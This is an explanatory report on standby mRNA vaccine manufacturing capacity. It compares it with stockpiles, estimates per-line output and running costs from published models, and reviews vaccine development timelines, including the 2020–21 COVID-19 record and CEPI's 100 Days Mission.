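# Standby mRNA vaccine manufacturing capacity for pandemics: speed, cost and use against engineered pathogens

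## What is standby mRNA capacity, and how does it differ from a vaccine stockpile?

Standby mRNA vaccine capacity is the ability to make mRNA vaccine in an emergency, beyond what current demand requires. Governments pay for it in advance by supporting a factory or reserving part of one. Stockpiling, the older way to prepare for a pandemic, means buying and storing vaccine, and it works only against diseases that scientists have already identified and made vaccines for. Standby capacity is for new pathogens (disease-causing organisms), whether they come from animals, laboratory accidents or deliberate engineering.

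An mRNA vaccine delivers messenger RNA, a molecule carrying genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the pathogen. The immune system learns to recognise that piece before it encounters the pathogen itself. Bare mRNA breaks down quickly in the body, so manufacturers enclose it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny fat particles that protect it and carry it into cells.

### What "platform" means

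An mRNA vaccine platform is a production method that stays nearly the same from one vaccine to the next, while the genetic sequence changes. Skerritt (2025), in *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle*, notes that mRNA products for very different diseases share a similar backbone and the same nanoparticle technology, and that the only significant change is the sequence encoding the pathogen's protein.

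COVID-19 vaccines go through such a swap almost every year. The 2025–26 version of Comirnaty, the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, carried mRNA for the spike protein of a variant called LP.8.1, according to *Selection of the 2026–2027 Formula for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2026), a briefing paper from the US medicines regulator, the FDA. By the spring of 2026 other variants had displaced LP.8.1. On 28 May the FDA's advisers recommended a variant called XFG, and the agency told manufacturers to switch to it in *COVID-19 Vaccines (2026-2027 Formula) for Use in the United States* (2026). The FDA approved the XFG version on 27 August, and it began shipping at once, according to Pharmacy Times in *FDA Approves XFG-Adapted COVID-19 Vaccine, mRNA for the 2026-2027 Season* (2026). The manufacturing process changes little in such an update. When the FDA cleared the 2024–25 versions, Drug Store News reported that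 the makers were using a process similar to the one for earlier formulas.

Those three months exclude earlier preparation, since every licensed manufacturer had told the FDA before the May meeting that it was ready to make an XFG vaccine. Regulators also require less data when the disease is familiar. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) will authorise an updated COVID-19 vaccine on manufacturing and non-clinical data if experience with earlier versions makes the response in people predictable. Skerritt points out that variants of an existing vaccine are the exception, and that a vaccine against a new disease usually needs its own clinical trials.

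US law defines "platform" more tightly. The FDA's draft guidance *Platform Technology Designation Program for Drug Development* (2024) gives the definition as a well-understood, reproducible technology that is essential to the product, can be used in more than one product, and helps a company make several products through a standardised process. According to a footnote in the guidance, manufacture should generally stay at the same site, and the agency may ask for further quality data if it moves. A company that brings a reserve plant into use in an emergency may therefore have to provide more evidence than one that changes the sequence in a plant already making the licensed vaccine.

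### Four things a government can buy

Vaccines are made in two stages. The first produces the drug substance, the active ingredient in bulk, which for these vaccines is mRNA enclosed in lipid nanoparticles. The second, called fill and finish, puts the bulk into vials or syringes, then inspects, labels and packs them. Different companies in different countries can handle the two stages, and a shortage in either one delays the doses. Governments can therefore store vaccine in bulk or as filled doses, and there are also two ways to hold the means of making it.

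| Purchase | Protects against | How it ages | Loss if no pandemic comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished doses | One known disease, within days | Vials expire; the pathogen may also change | The price of the doses, again at every replacement |
| Bulk ingredient | One known disease, after filling | More slowly than vials; the pathogen may still change | The price of the bulk and its storage |
| Warm plant | Any disease the platform can handle | Equipment, skills and quality systems decay without regular work | The running cost, less any income from routine products |
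| Reservation contract | Any disease the platform can handle, up to the agreed volume | It lapses at the end of its term | The yearly fee |

Stored doses are by far the fastest option for an outbreak that somebody foresaw. After Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in 2024, the Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied more than 2,700 doses of an experimental vaccine. Health workers began to receive it within ten days (Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues, 2025, *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*), sooner than any factory could have supplied it.

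The weakness of a stockpile is that its doses expire. The United States once held about 28 million doses of Jynneos, a conventional (non-mRNA) vaccine against smallpox and mpox. By 2017 they had passed their three-year expiry date, and officials chose not to replace them, according to Becker's Hospital Review. They put the money into a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life, which was still waiting for approval when mpox reached the country in May 2022. The usable stock that month was 2,400 doses, enough for 1,200 people. Maintaining a stockpile of *N* doses with a shelf life of *L* years takes *N/L* new doses every year. For Jynneos that meant more than nine million doses a year, for a disease that was barely present in the country.

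Vaccine keeps longer in bulk but has to be bottled before use, which caused delays in the 2022 mpox outbreak. The US government also owned bulk Jynneos, stored in Denmark. A health department spokesperson told CNN (2022) that officials had hesitated to use it because vaccine loses years of shelf life once it leaves bulk storage. They ordered the first half-million doses from bulk on 10 June, more than three weeks after the first confirmed case, and none had arrived by early August. Another five million, ordered in July, would start to arrive only late in the year, with many due in 2023. The delay was partly because the manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, had booked other clients and could not bottle the vaccine for months.

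Stored vaccine can also become outdated as the virus changes, even if the doses are well preserved. Since 2005 the United States has stockpiled vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, aiming to cover 20 million critical workers, according to *Safety and immunogenicity of influenza A(H5N1) vaccine stored up to twelve years* (2019). That trial found no drop in the immune response to the oldest stored vaccine, according to the results that Global & Disaster Medicine reprinted in *Is the influenza A(H5N1) vaccine still effective even after 12 years* (2019). But the stockpiled strains date from about 2004 and 2005, and the virus has changed since then. *Avian Influenza Virus A(H5Nx) and Prepandemic Candidate Vaccines* predicts that stored vaccines will only partly match a pandemic strain, but says they could still prime the immune systems of first responders and high-risk patients until a better vaccine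 arrives.

### Warm plants, cold plants and contracts

Standby capacity is not yet tied to a particular viral sequence, so a change in the virus cannot make it obsolete, but it decays in other ways. A cold plant is built and then left idle. A warm plant has staff at work, passes its inspections and produces at a low rate, so it can quickly move from routine to emergency output, known as surge production. Shafira and McDonnell (2025) strongly favor warm plants in *What We Know (and Don't Know) About Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*, a review for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Before a dormant plant can expand output, its owner must requalify equipment, rehire or retrain staff, rebuild supply chains and satisfy regulators again. Building a plant after the outbreak begins is worse. They cite a Pfizer site in the United States that took five years and $600 million.

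Under a reservation contract, a government pays a manufacturer a yearly fee for priority access to its capacity. The government doesn't have to own a factory, and the contract can cover whichever step is likely to run short. Kim and colleagues at CEPI, an international funder of vaccines against epidemic diseases, include emergency-access contracts for production sites and quality-control laboratories among the things to settle before an outbreak. The United States lacked such a contract for filling in June 2022. But a manufacturer that holds space open gives up other work, and if it has no spare room, an emergency order displaces whatever the plant was making.

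Governments can combine the two approaches. The US pandemic influenza programme has both stored vaccine and contracts with domestic manufacturers, according to *Strategic Implementation and Deployment of the U.S. National Pre-pandemic Influenza Vaccine Stockpile* from BARDA, the agency that pays for the country's medical defences against pandemics and attacks. The official targets are to have the first finished doses within three months of a pandemic declaration and enough to meet public demand within four (Oshansky, 2024, *Vaccines for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*).

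A stockpile and a standby plant complement each other. Suppose a stockpile holds 40 million doses, two for each of 20 million workers, and a plant needs three months to start and then makes 20 million doses a month. The stockpile can supply all its doses on the first day, but they help only if planners guessed the disease correctly. The plant delivers nothing in the first three months, matches the stockpile's total by the end of month five, and has made 180 million doses by the end of the year.

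This report compares the price of standby schemes in dose-years. A dose-year is the ability to make one dose per year, held for one year. If a government pays $50 million a year for the ability to make 100 million doses a year, it pays 50 cents per dose-year. This covers only the capacity, and the doses themselves cost extra. Shafira and McDonnell found that most studies count a theoretical maximum, and that realistic output is typically 40 to 60 per cent lower, which would raise the 50 cents to between 83 cents and $1.25. Some studies count vials or people covered instead of doses, so their capacity figures may not be comparable.

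### Where the idea came from

The shortage of 2021 turned planners' long-standing worry about vaccine factories into policy. Shafira and McDonnell describe how COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, repeatedly cut its supply forecasts while 68 countries ran out of stock. Production estimates routinely exceeded actual output by 30 to 50 per cent. Export restrictions on one of the scheme's main suppliers stopped deliveries to Africa, where only about 3 per cent of people were fully vaccinated by September 2021, according to the interview with CEPI's head, Richard Hatchett, in McKinsey's *Accelerating pandemic response efforts*. Hatchett later named the uneven spread of factories and scarcity as two root causes of the inequity. "Where there is scarcity there will be inequity," he said, as the World Economic Forum (2023) reported, and he called this the driver of the 100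 Days Mission, the goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation and first large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. More standby capacity addresses the scarcity, but factories will still be unevenly spread if all of it is in a few rich countries.

The best-known early proposal came from Moncef Slaoui, the immunologist who led the scientific side of Operation Warp Speed, the US crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. He had already tried something similar as head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, where in about 2015 he began planning a non-profit division that would make only outbreak vaccines. GSK bought a defunct plant in Rockville, Maryland, for the division and looked for someone to share the cost. The US government was not interested, CEPI declined to fund it, and the plan went no further.

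In January 2021, as he was leaving government, Slaoui revived the idea. He told Pink Sheet, in *Permanent Vaccine Facility Should Be On Standby For Future Pandemics*, that no company keeps an idle site waiting for a pandemic, so manufacturers had to take over busy plants or build new ones. In an interview with *Science* that month, which appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Proud of Vaccine Success, Warp Speed's Ex–Science Head Talks Politics* (2021), he called for a dedicated facility. Between pandemics, its staff would develop vaccines against one known outbreak agent after another and so become "incredibly skilled and trained at going fast". This is a warm plant in the terms above, kept warm by research instead of routine sales, though it was not specifically an mRNA plant. Slaoui also thought the government should hold a licence to the new vaccine technologies for pandemic use only.

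He estimated that the plant would cost $300 million to $500 million a year, compared with pandemic losses to the US economy of $23 billion a day. A year of the plant would therefore cost about as much as 20 to 30 minutes of the pandemic. This comparison favors the plant, because the plant must be funded every year, including years without a pandemic, and would prevent only part of the loss. Even so, fifty years at the higher figure would cost $25 billion, slightly more than one day's losses.

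### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters see standby capacity as insurance, with the buyer paying a modest, certain premium to prepare for a rare but enormous disaster. Unlike a stockpile, they argue, it does not require the buyer to name the disease in advance. On this view, a decade without a pandemic is no evidence that the money was wasted.

The most common objection is that the plants will stand empty. "If you build that capacity, it will sit there idle," one interviewee told Shafira and McDonnell, and people in the same interview thought capacity used only for pandemics was financially impossible without other products to sell. This is a strong argument against cold plants but a weaker one against warm plants. Shafira and McDonnell want governments to keep production lines running between crises through pooled purchases of routine vaccines. The remaining problem is finding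 enough routine demand.

Other critics doubt the technology. *From Global Insights to Local Action*, a review of readiness for H5N1 that otherwise favours mRNA, lists high production costs and storage at −80 °C as the main drawbacks. Protection is another worry. The FDA's briefing paper includes an estimate that the 2025–26 Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine cut emergency and urgent-care visits by 57 per cent about four weeks after the injection, and notes that effectiveness declines with time. That estimate comes from a population with years of past infections and vaccinations, so it is a poor guide to how well a first vaccine would work against an entirely new virus. But Kim and colleagues judge protein vaccines, which might replace mRNA in the reserve, to be less adaptable to new pathogens.

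The third objection is that manufacturing is not the main bottleneck. An unknown disease needs a vaccine design, animal studies and human trials before mass production is useful, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the shortest path to emergency authorisation takes 200 to 230 days even with current best practice. One interviewee in Shafira and McDonnell's review counted 200 to 300 separate production inputs, and a shortage of filters or vials can halt a working plant. The doses must then be administered. When Slaoui spoke to *Science*, the United States had distributed 41 million doses to the states, which had administered about half of them. "Overall, we're failing, because the objective is to immunize," he said. He still called manufacturing the hardest problem the programme had faced. Both problems occurred in the same year, when American states had doses they could not administer and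 COVAX could not supply some countries.

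## How is an mRNA vaccine made, and how much can one plant produce?

Most vaccine factories grow bacteria, animal cells, or a virus inside eggs. An mRNA plant makes its active ingredient in a tank of enzymes and chemicals, with no living cells in the main reaction, so the plant can be small and production quick. Cell-based vaccines commonly need 2,000-litre tanks and can take months per batch. An mRNA batch takes about two and a half days in a tank of 30 to 50 litres, according to Kis and Rizvi's 2021 report for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, *How to Make Enough Vaccine for the World in One Year*. No company publishes its full process, so outsiders reconstruct it from patents, trial records and conversations with suppliers.

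### From DNA to vial

Production begins with a DNA template, which carries the genetic sequence for the chosen piece of the pathogen. Manufacturers insert the sequence into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into bacteria, which copy it every time they divide. The manufacturers then extract the plasmids and cut the rings open with an enzyme. One template can yield more than 500 strands of mRNA, according to BioNTech's *What is plasmid DNA?* (2023), so a production line needs little DNA. Kis and Rizvi estimate that a 30-litre reactor needs about half a kilogram a year.

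In the reactor, an enzyme called T7 RNA polymerase copies the template into RNA by linking nucleotides, RNA's four building blocks, one after another. This step, transcription, takes two to six hours. According to the review *In-process analytics for IVT mRNA manufacturing*, it is limited by nucleotide supply, magnesium availability, template quality, and pyrophosphate, a by-product that inhibits the reaction. Manufacturers can add another enzyme to break down the pyrophosphate, or feed in the ingredients gradually.

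The RNA also needs a cap, a small chemical structure at its front end, or the body's cells would treat the strand as foreign. Pfizer and BioNTech put a ready-made cap molecule into the reaction, while Moderna attaches the cap afterwards with enzymes. Each strand takes up only one cap molecule, but the reaction works well only when cap molecules are about as concentrated as nucleotides, so nearly all the unused cap is wasted after each batch (Nair, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *Integrated in vitro transcription and oligo-dT affinity chromatography enable multi-cycle reagent recycling*). Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna also replace one of the four nucleotides with a modified version, which makes the RNA more stable, reduces the immune reaction against the RNA itself, and lets cells make more protein from it. CureVac, a German company whose COVID-19 candidate appears in the models below, used the natural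 nucleotide.

The next step is to purify the mRNA. An enzyme destroys the leftover template, and filters hold back the large mRNA strands while smaller molecules wash through. A chromatography column, packed with material that binds some molecules and lets others pass, removes more impurities.

The purified mRNA, dissolved in a water-based solution, then mixes with a stream of ethanol carrying four lipids: an ionisable lipid (the newest component), a phospholipid, cholesterol, and a lipid joined to polyethylene glycol. The lipids close around the RNA and form nanoparticles. More filtering removes the ethanol, and the bulk vaccine passes through a final sterile filter into plastic bags of perhaps ten litres. Because ethanol is highly flammable, Jomary (2026) notes in *Strategies to Boost Vaccines Manufacturing Capability* that designers must follow explosion-safety rules, which also apply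 to any factory converting to mRNA.

Mixing the mRNA with lipids limits how often a production line can start a new batch. Kis and Rizvi allowed 14 hours for mixing, or just over 19 with preparation and cleaning. With three hours between batches, a line can start one about every 22 hours, although each batch takes 59 hours from start to finish. The line therefore completes about 370 batches in a 345-day year. Larger mixers, or several working side by side, would shorten the time between starts without changing the reactor.

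Laboratories then check that the strands are intact and properly capped and have the right sequence, that few impurities remain, and that cells make the intended protein. Testing takes far longer than production. At BioNTech it takes four to five weeks, according to Kis and Rizvi. Tests on successive batches can overlap, so testing delays the first doses but does not reduce the yearly total.

Fill and finish usually takes place at another site. For this stage Kis and Rizvi assumed a speed of 400 vials a minute, machines working at 60 per cent of their potential, and a loss of 5 per cent of the vaccine.

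### What changes with a new vaccine

According to Kis and Rizvi, only the template changes when a plant switches to a new vaccine. The equipment, lipids, other ingredients, filling process and test methods stay the same. Much of the equipment, such as reactor linings, tubing and filters, is single-use plastic that workers throw away after every batch, so they don't have to clean steel vessels and prove that no trace of the last vaccine remains. Jomary cites a study in which single-use equipment cut floor space by 38 per cent and staff by 21 per cent compared with a steel plant.

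Switching to a new vaccine requires some changes beyond the template. The test of sequence identity has to look for the new sequence, and the test of protein production needs a way to detect the new protein. Sequences also behave differently in the reactor. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stover, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Model‐Based Optimization of Fed‐Batch In Vitro Transcription*, worked with a sequence known to be sensitive to salt. They calculated the best way to feed in the ingredients and made twice as much RNA as a rule-of-thumb approach did. A plant that switches to a new vaccine in an emergency may get a lower yield than it did with earlier vaccines until its engineers have adjusted the reaction.

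### The output of one production line

In December 2020, engineers at Imperial College London calculated what it would take to supply the world with mRNA vaccines. In *Resources, Production Scales and Time Required for Producing RNA Vaccines*, Kis, Kontoravdi and colleagues (2020) used software for designing drug plants to simulate the production of five vaccines. They assumed a demand of 8 billion doses a year, about half of what two doses for everyone would require. They also assumed that the largest feasible reactor was 30 litres, with a yield of 5 grams of RNA per litre, give or take 20 per cent, and losses of 44 per cent in purification and mixing. These were informed guesses, because nobody had yet published results from the process at this scale.

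They found that the world would need 21 to 31 production lines running all year for a vaccine with 100 micrograms of RNA per dose, the amount in Moderna's. One line with a 1-litre reactor would be enough for a hypothetical vaccine needing only 0.1 micrograms per dose.

A 30-litre batch at the middle yield of 5 grams per litre makes 150 grams of RNA. Eight billion doses of 100 micrograms contain 800 kilograms, which took 9,030 batches in the simulation at the high yield and 13,544 at the low one. Each batch therefore delivered an average of about 89 grams of finished bulk at the high yield and 59 grams at the low one, in both cases 49 per cent of the RNA made in the reactor. At the middle yield, the same percentage gives 74 grams, less than the 84 grams that a 44 per cent loss would leave. The assumed failure of one batch in twenty explains part of the difference, but the rest has no obvious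 explanation.

The yearly output of a line is then

doses per year = (V × c × s × n) ÷ d

where V is the reactor volume, c the RNA made per litre, s the share that survives into finished bulk, n the number of batches a year, and d the RNA in one dose. The Imperial model has 444 batches a year, more than Kis and Rizvi's later 370. With V at 30 litres, c at 5 grams, s at 0.49 and d at 100 micrograms, the line makes about 330 million doses a year. With 30 micrograms, the amount in Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine, it makes 1.1 billion.

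| RNA per dose (micrograms) | Vaccine | Doses per 30-litre batch | Doses per line per year | Lines needed for 8 billion doses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Moderna | 0.74 million | 330 million | 25 |
| 30 | Pfizer–BioNTech | 2.5 million | 1.1 billion | 8 |
| 12 | CureVac's candidate | 6.2 million | 2.7 billion | 3 |
| 1 | Imperial's self-amplifying candidate | 74 million | 33 billion | A quarter of one |
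| 0.1 | Hypothetical self-amplifying vaccine | 740 million | 330 billion | A fortieth of one |

Twenty-five lines is within the published range of 21 to 31. The paper also estimates that a single line would take 19 to 29 years to make all 8 billion doses of 100 micrograms, but at 444 batches a year it would take 20 to 31. The published estimate matches 471 batches a year, the rate for the 1-litre process. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

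Two years later, Kis, Tak and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-response adenoviral vector and RNA vaccine manufacturing*, sampled 10,000 combinations of reactor size, yield, failure rate, dose and prices instead of using a few fixed cases. Their median time to make a billion mRNA doses on one line was 0.40 years, with the middle half of the results between 0.23 and 0.67. That implies 2.5 billion doses a year, over twice the earlier figure for 30 micrograms. Almost all of the difference comes from reactor size, which ranged from 2 to 200 litres in the new model, with a median of about 70. Both models give about 36 million doses a year per litre of reactor, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the same lead author used the same software for both.

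### Why dose size matters more than reactor size

In the formula, halving the amount of mRNA per dose adds as many doses as doubling the reactor volume. The amount per dose matters more in practice, partly because it could vary much more widely. The Imperial team considered amounts from 0.1 to 100 micrograms, a thousandfold range, but reactors only from 1 to 50 litres and yields from 2 to 7 grams per litre. In the 2022 model, the amount per dose had the larger effect on yearly output even though it varied only thirtyfold and reactor volume varied a hundredfold.

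A smaller dose also saves money, since halving the dose halves the ingredients needed for each person. A bigger reactor barely lowers the cost per dose, because doubling its size doubles the ingredients that go into it. Kis and Rizvi calculated what it would take to make 8 billion doses in six months, after another six months for fitting out existing factories. Moderna's vaccine would need 55 production lines and about $23 billion, while Pfizer–BioNTech's, with its smaller dose, would need 17 lines and $9.4 billion. Cutting the dose raises output at every plant at once, with no construction.

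Nobody knows the dose for a new disease until trials in people have established it. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech chose doses that differed more than threefold for the same virus. A government that reserves "a billion doses a year" on the assumption of 30 micrograms per dose has reserved 30 kilograms of RNA a year. If the new vaccine needs 100 micrograms, that is 300 million doses, enough for 150 million people at two doses each. A contract written in kilograms of RNA, or in batches, would make it clear that the number of doses depends on the dose size.

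Self-amplifying RNA is the main hope for much smaller doses. It encodes both the vaccine protein and an enzyme, from a group of viruses called alphaviruses, that copies the RNA inside the cell, so each strand produces far more protein. In the Imperial model, a 30-litre line could make 8 billion doses of 0.1 micrograms in eight days, and the filling machines would then limit output.

That result depends on the generous assumptions that a 0.1-microgram dose would protect people and that one dose would be enough. No developer had a vaccine at that dose in trials. The smallest dose among the candidates was 1 microgram, in Imperial's own vaccine, then in early trials. In 2023 Japan approved a self-amplifying COVID-19 vaccine at 5 micrograms. At that dose, a 30-litre line would make about 6.6 billion doses a year, six times its output at 30 micrograms but far from the eight-day figure.

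The other assumption is that self-amplifying RNA is as easy to make as ordinary mRNA. Its strands are much longer, and transcription often stops before they are complete. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of In Vitro Transcription by Design of Experiment*, describe the resulting poor integrity as the key challenge in manufacturing these vaccines. If a plant has to discard more of each batch, the s in the formula falls. But even if s halved, a dose six times smaller would triple a line's output, and a dose thirty times smaller would raise it fifteenfold.

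### What a line costs to run and to leave idle

Kis and Rizvi put the capital cost of a 30-litre line at $58 million and the cost of running it at full capacity at $636 million a year. They used a slightly lower output than the Imperial model, 29 kilograms of RNA a year, which is enough for 292 million 100-microgram doses or 972 million 30-microgram doses. At that output, the active ingredient costs about $2.18 per 100-microgram dose or 65 cents per 30-microgram dose. Filling adds 27 cents a dose in ten-dose vials and 37 cents in five-dose vials.

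Ingredients make up more than 70 per cent of the running cost, and the cap molecule alone, at roughly $4,000 a gram, is almost half of that. Single-use plastics, filters and similar supplies account for another 24 per cent, labour for under 3 per cent and the facility itself for about 1 per cent. Later estimates are similar. In the 2022 model, capacity for a billion 30-microgram doses a year cost a median of $70 million to build and $720 million a year to run. The running cost works out at 72 cents a dose before filling, so the paper's figure of $2.39 a dose including filling looks wrong for 30 micrograms and is closer to the cost of a 100-microgram dose.

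This cost structure suits standby capacity unusually well, because an idle line uses no ingredients or plastics. Kis and colleagues contrast it with that of adenovirus vaccines, such as AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, whose makers grow a harmless virus in living cells. The fixed costs of buildings and staff dominate for those vaccines, so unused capacity is expensive.

Kis and Rizvi's cost shares allow a rough estimate of what it costs to keep a plant idle. Labour, the facility and all other costs except ingredients and supplies make up less than 5 per cent of the total, or less than about $32 million a year for a line that keeps its whole staff. That is about 3 cents per dose-year, as defined earlier, for 30-microgram doses and 11 cents for 100-microgram ones. A real scheme would cost more, because the estimate leaves out filling capacity, stocks of ingredients, the manufacturer's profit,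 and the practice batches that keep a plant ready. Each batch uses about $1.6 million of ingredients and supplies, so one a month would add some $20 million a year unless somebody buys the vaccine.

The capital figures are probably too low as well. Kis and Rizvi's plan comes to about $230 million for a factory with four lines, mostly in existing buildings, whereas the new Pfizer site that Shafira and McDonnell described cost $600 million.

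By the same numbers, a government that pays to keep a line idle has covered perhaps a twentieth of the cost of running it at full speed. The rest has to be paid in the emergency, and suppliers must have the ingredients in stock, including about 50 kilograms of cap molecule per line per year.

Manufacturers could cut costs by reusing ingredients. Nair and colleagues, at the University of Sheffield, ran the transcription mixture through a column that captures the finished RNA, then put what flowed past, including the unused cap molecule, into the next reaction. Over five cycles this cut the cost of the four main ingredients from $41.80 to $18.90 per milligram of RNA, while purity and protein production held steady. But the five cycles took almost 11 hours and made slightly less RNA than one conventional run made in four hours. A plant trying to make as many doses as possible in a hurry would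 do better with the conventional method. If the cap molecule were scarce, recycling could stretch the supply more than threefold.

### Models and real plants

Early figures from two manufacturers show that real factories can produce much more or much less than the 30-litre model. Lonza, the Swiss company that makes vaccine ingredients for Moderna, planned four lines, each producing 100 million doses a year. At 100 micrograms a dose, each line would make 10 kilograms of RNA a year, less than a third of the model's output.

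BioNTech's plant in Marburg, Germany, made larger batches than the model assumes. One batch was enough for around eight million doses, according to BioNTech (2021), and the plant could make up to a billion doses a year once fully running, with 400 employees, half of them working in round-the-clock shifts. Eight million doses of 30 micrograms contain 240 grams of RNA, more than three times the model's 74. But a billion doses a year is only 125 such batches, or about one every three days, compared with more than one a day in the model. The larger batches roughly offset the lower frequency, so the annual total is close to the model's 1.1 billion.

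BioNTech did not publish the size of its reactor. With the model's yields, making 240 grams would require a tank of nearly 100 litres, well above the limit the Imperial team had thought feasible. Alternatively, the plant's yield may be higher than the model's, which recent measurements make plausible. Nair and colleagues' conventional run gave 84 milligrams of purified RNA from 8 millilitres, or 10.5 grams per litre, about three times the purified yield implied by Kis and Rizvi's assumptions. If a 30-litre reactor matched this and a fifth of the RNA was then lost in mixing with lipids, one batch would make about 8.4 million doses, close to Marburg's figure. However, the 8-millilitre reaction was nearly 4,000 times smaller, and yields often fall when a process is scaled up.

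Some engineers hope to replace batches with a continuous flow. Jomary argues that continuous production needs smaller equipment and less space for the same output. The published evidence so far covers single steps. *Continuous Purification of mRNA Produced by In Vitro Transcription* (Wang, Javidanbardan and colleagues, 2026) describes a membrane system at Pennsylvania State University that ran for more than 24 hours without clogging. In tests it removed 99.7 per cent of a leftover nucleotide with no measurable loss of mRNA. It was less effective against a protein impurity, which stuck to the RNA. Continuous purification alone would not raise a plant's output while mixing with lipids remains the slowest stage.

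BioNTech says its Marburg plant can now make enough mRNA for up to three billion vaccines a year, more than its official capacity in 2021 (BioSpace, *BioNTech moves to close multiple manufacturing plants, affecting 1,860 jobs*). The plant has eight production suites and about 450 employees. At 30 micrograms a dose, three billion doses require 90 kilograms of RNA, slightly less than three of the model's lines would produce, so the claim is technically plausible. At the 2021 batch size, this would take 375 batches a year, three times the earlier rate, with hardly any more staff.

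Three billion is also more than BioNTech and its partners delivered from all their plants in 2021, about 2.6 billion doses according to BioNTech's *Annual Report 2021*. The rating is best read as a theoretical maximum. If the discount of 40 to 60 per cent that Shafira and McDonnell found typical applies here, the plant would make 1.2 to 1.8 billion doses in a real emergency, still enough for two doses for everyone in the European Union. However, Anadolu Ajansı's *BioNTech, Almanya ve Singapur'daki üretim tesislerini kapatıyor* reported in September 2026 that BioNTech had found no buyer for the site and planned to stop work there at the start of 2028.

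## How quickly could doses follow the discovery of a new virus?

A plant's output is useful only once developers have a vaccine and regulators have authorized it. mRNA developers have gone from an unknown virus to mass vaccination only once, in 2020 and 2021, so the dates of that effort are the best guide to how long each step takes.

### The record of 2020 and 2021

Scientists posted the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus online on 10 January 2020. Laboratories had mRNA vaccine candidates about a week later, according to the US National Academies' *Manufacturing Science* (2022). Vaccines that use a harmless virus as a carrier took three weeks to reach that point, and protein vaccines took two months. The first trial in people began after about 66 days for mRNA, three months for carrier viruses and six months for proteins.

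Moderna's vaccine went from the sequence to authorisation in the United States in 343 days.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 to 13 January | 3 |
| Making and testing the first trial batch | 13 January to 24 February | 42 |
| Permission and preparation for the first trial | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Efficacy trial, up to the first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
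| Application and review | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

The design took 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). Trials in people took 245 days, more than two-thirds of the total. *Rapid development and deployment of high‐volume vaccines for pandemic response* (Kis, Kontoravdi and colleagues, 2020) gives 42 days as Moderna's time to human testing, but that period ended when the company shipped its batch to the US National Institutes of Health, three weeks before the first injection. Pfizer and BioNTech were slightly faster overall. Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December, 327 days after the sequence was published, and the FDA followed on 11 December.

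Few doses were ready by then. Pfizer had cut its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million because raw materials were short. The National Academies list some of the nanoparticle lipids among the scarce supplies, and pipette tips also ran out.

Output then rose throughout 2021. Moderna's quarterly results show that it delivered 102 million doses in the first quarter (34 million a month) and 297 million in the last (99 million a month). Pfizer and BioNTech delivered their first billion doses by July, at an average of about 130 million a month, and their second billion by early November, at about 290 million a month. Together, the companies reached nearly 400 million doses a month about 21 months after scientists learned the virus's sequence.

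### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI wants to do as much of this work as possible in the years before an outbreak. According to its *What will it take?*, a vaccine that arrived 100 days after the sequence would have come in April 2020, when just over 2 million cases had been recorded worldwide. By December there had been almost 70 million. The comparison makes the plan look better than it would have been, because the first doses would have been few in April too.

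Most of the advance work goes into prototype vaccines. Developers would build a library of vaccine candidates for about two dozen virus families. When a new virus appeared, they would adapt the candidate for a related virus, which would spare them the slow search for the part of the virus that provokes an immune response, according to *CEPI's 100-day mission to develop a new vaccine* (Devex). Something similar happened by luck with SARS-CoV-2 in 2020. Researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had already found a small change that holds the spike protein in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. The same change worked for the new virus, and developers adopted it at once.

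Testing prototypes in people also shows which doses a platform needs and which side effects it causes, and it gives manufacturers a settled process. CEPI has gone furthest with influenza. In April 2026, before any H5 pandemic, Moderna began a large, final-stage (Phase 3) trial of an mRNA vaccine against H5 bird flu, with up to $54.3 million from CEPI (Moderna, 2026).

Trial plans can also be prepared before an outbreak. In February 2024, researchers at a World Health Organization (WHO) workshop finished the core protocol for a trial of treatments for Ebola and related diseases. When Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda that September, the trial was enrolling patients within three weeks, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026). The secretariat is a temporary body that tracks the Mission.

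Funders and regulators also have to agree on what should trigger the work. In Healio's *CEPI's moon shot* (2022), Melanie Saville, then CEPI's head of vaccine research, listed possible triggers, including confirmed spread between people, failing control measures and severe disease. For a virus that might kill many of the people it infects, she wanted manufacturers to be making trial doses already: "If you wait and see what happens, you lose crucial time."

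During the 100 days, developers would adapt the prototype, make a trial batch and test it in people while factories started large-scale production. Regulators would then decide whether to grant emergency authorisation based on early data.

A COVID-style efficacy trial does not fit into that 100-day schedule. In October 2020 the FDA asked vaccine makers for a median of at least two months' safety follow-up after the last dose. With Moderna's four-week gap between doses, the median participant would reach that point about 88 days after the first injection, leaving 12 days for everything else. CEPI (2022) estimated that the best existing methods would take 250 to 300 days if an efficacy trial had to finish before emergency authorisation, assuming that the virus had a familiar relative and a fast vaccine platform was already in use. Kim and colleagues later estimated 200 to 230 days, which is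 still at least twice the target.

Progress towards the 100-day target has been slow. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), which also described sharp cuts in research budgets in the United States and Europe. Most candidate vaccines, drugs and tests have stalled at Phase 1, the first small safety trials, according to the secretariat's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026).

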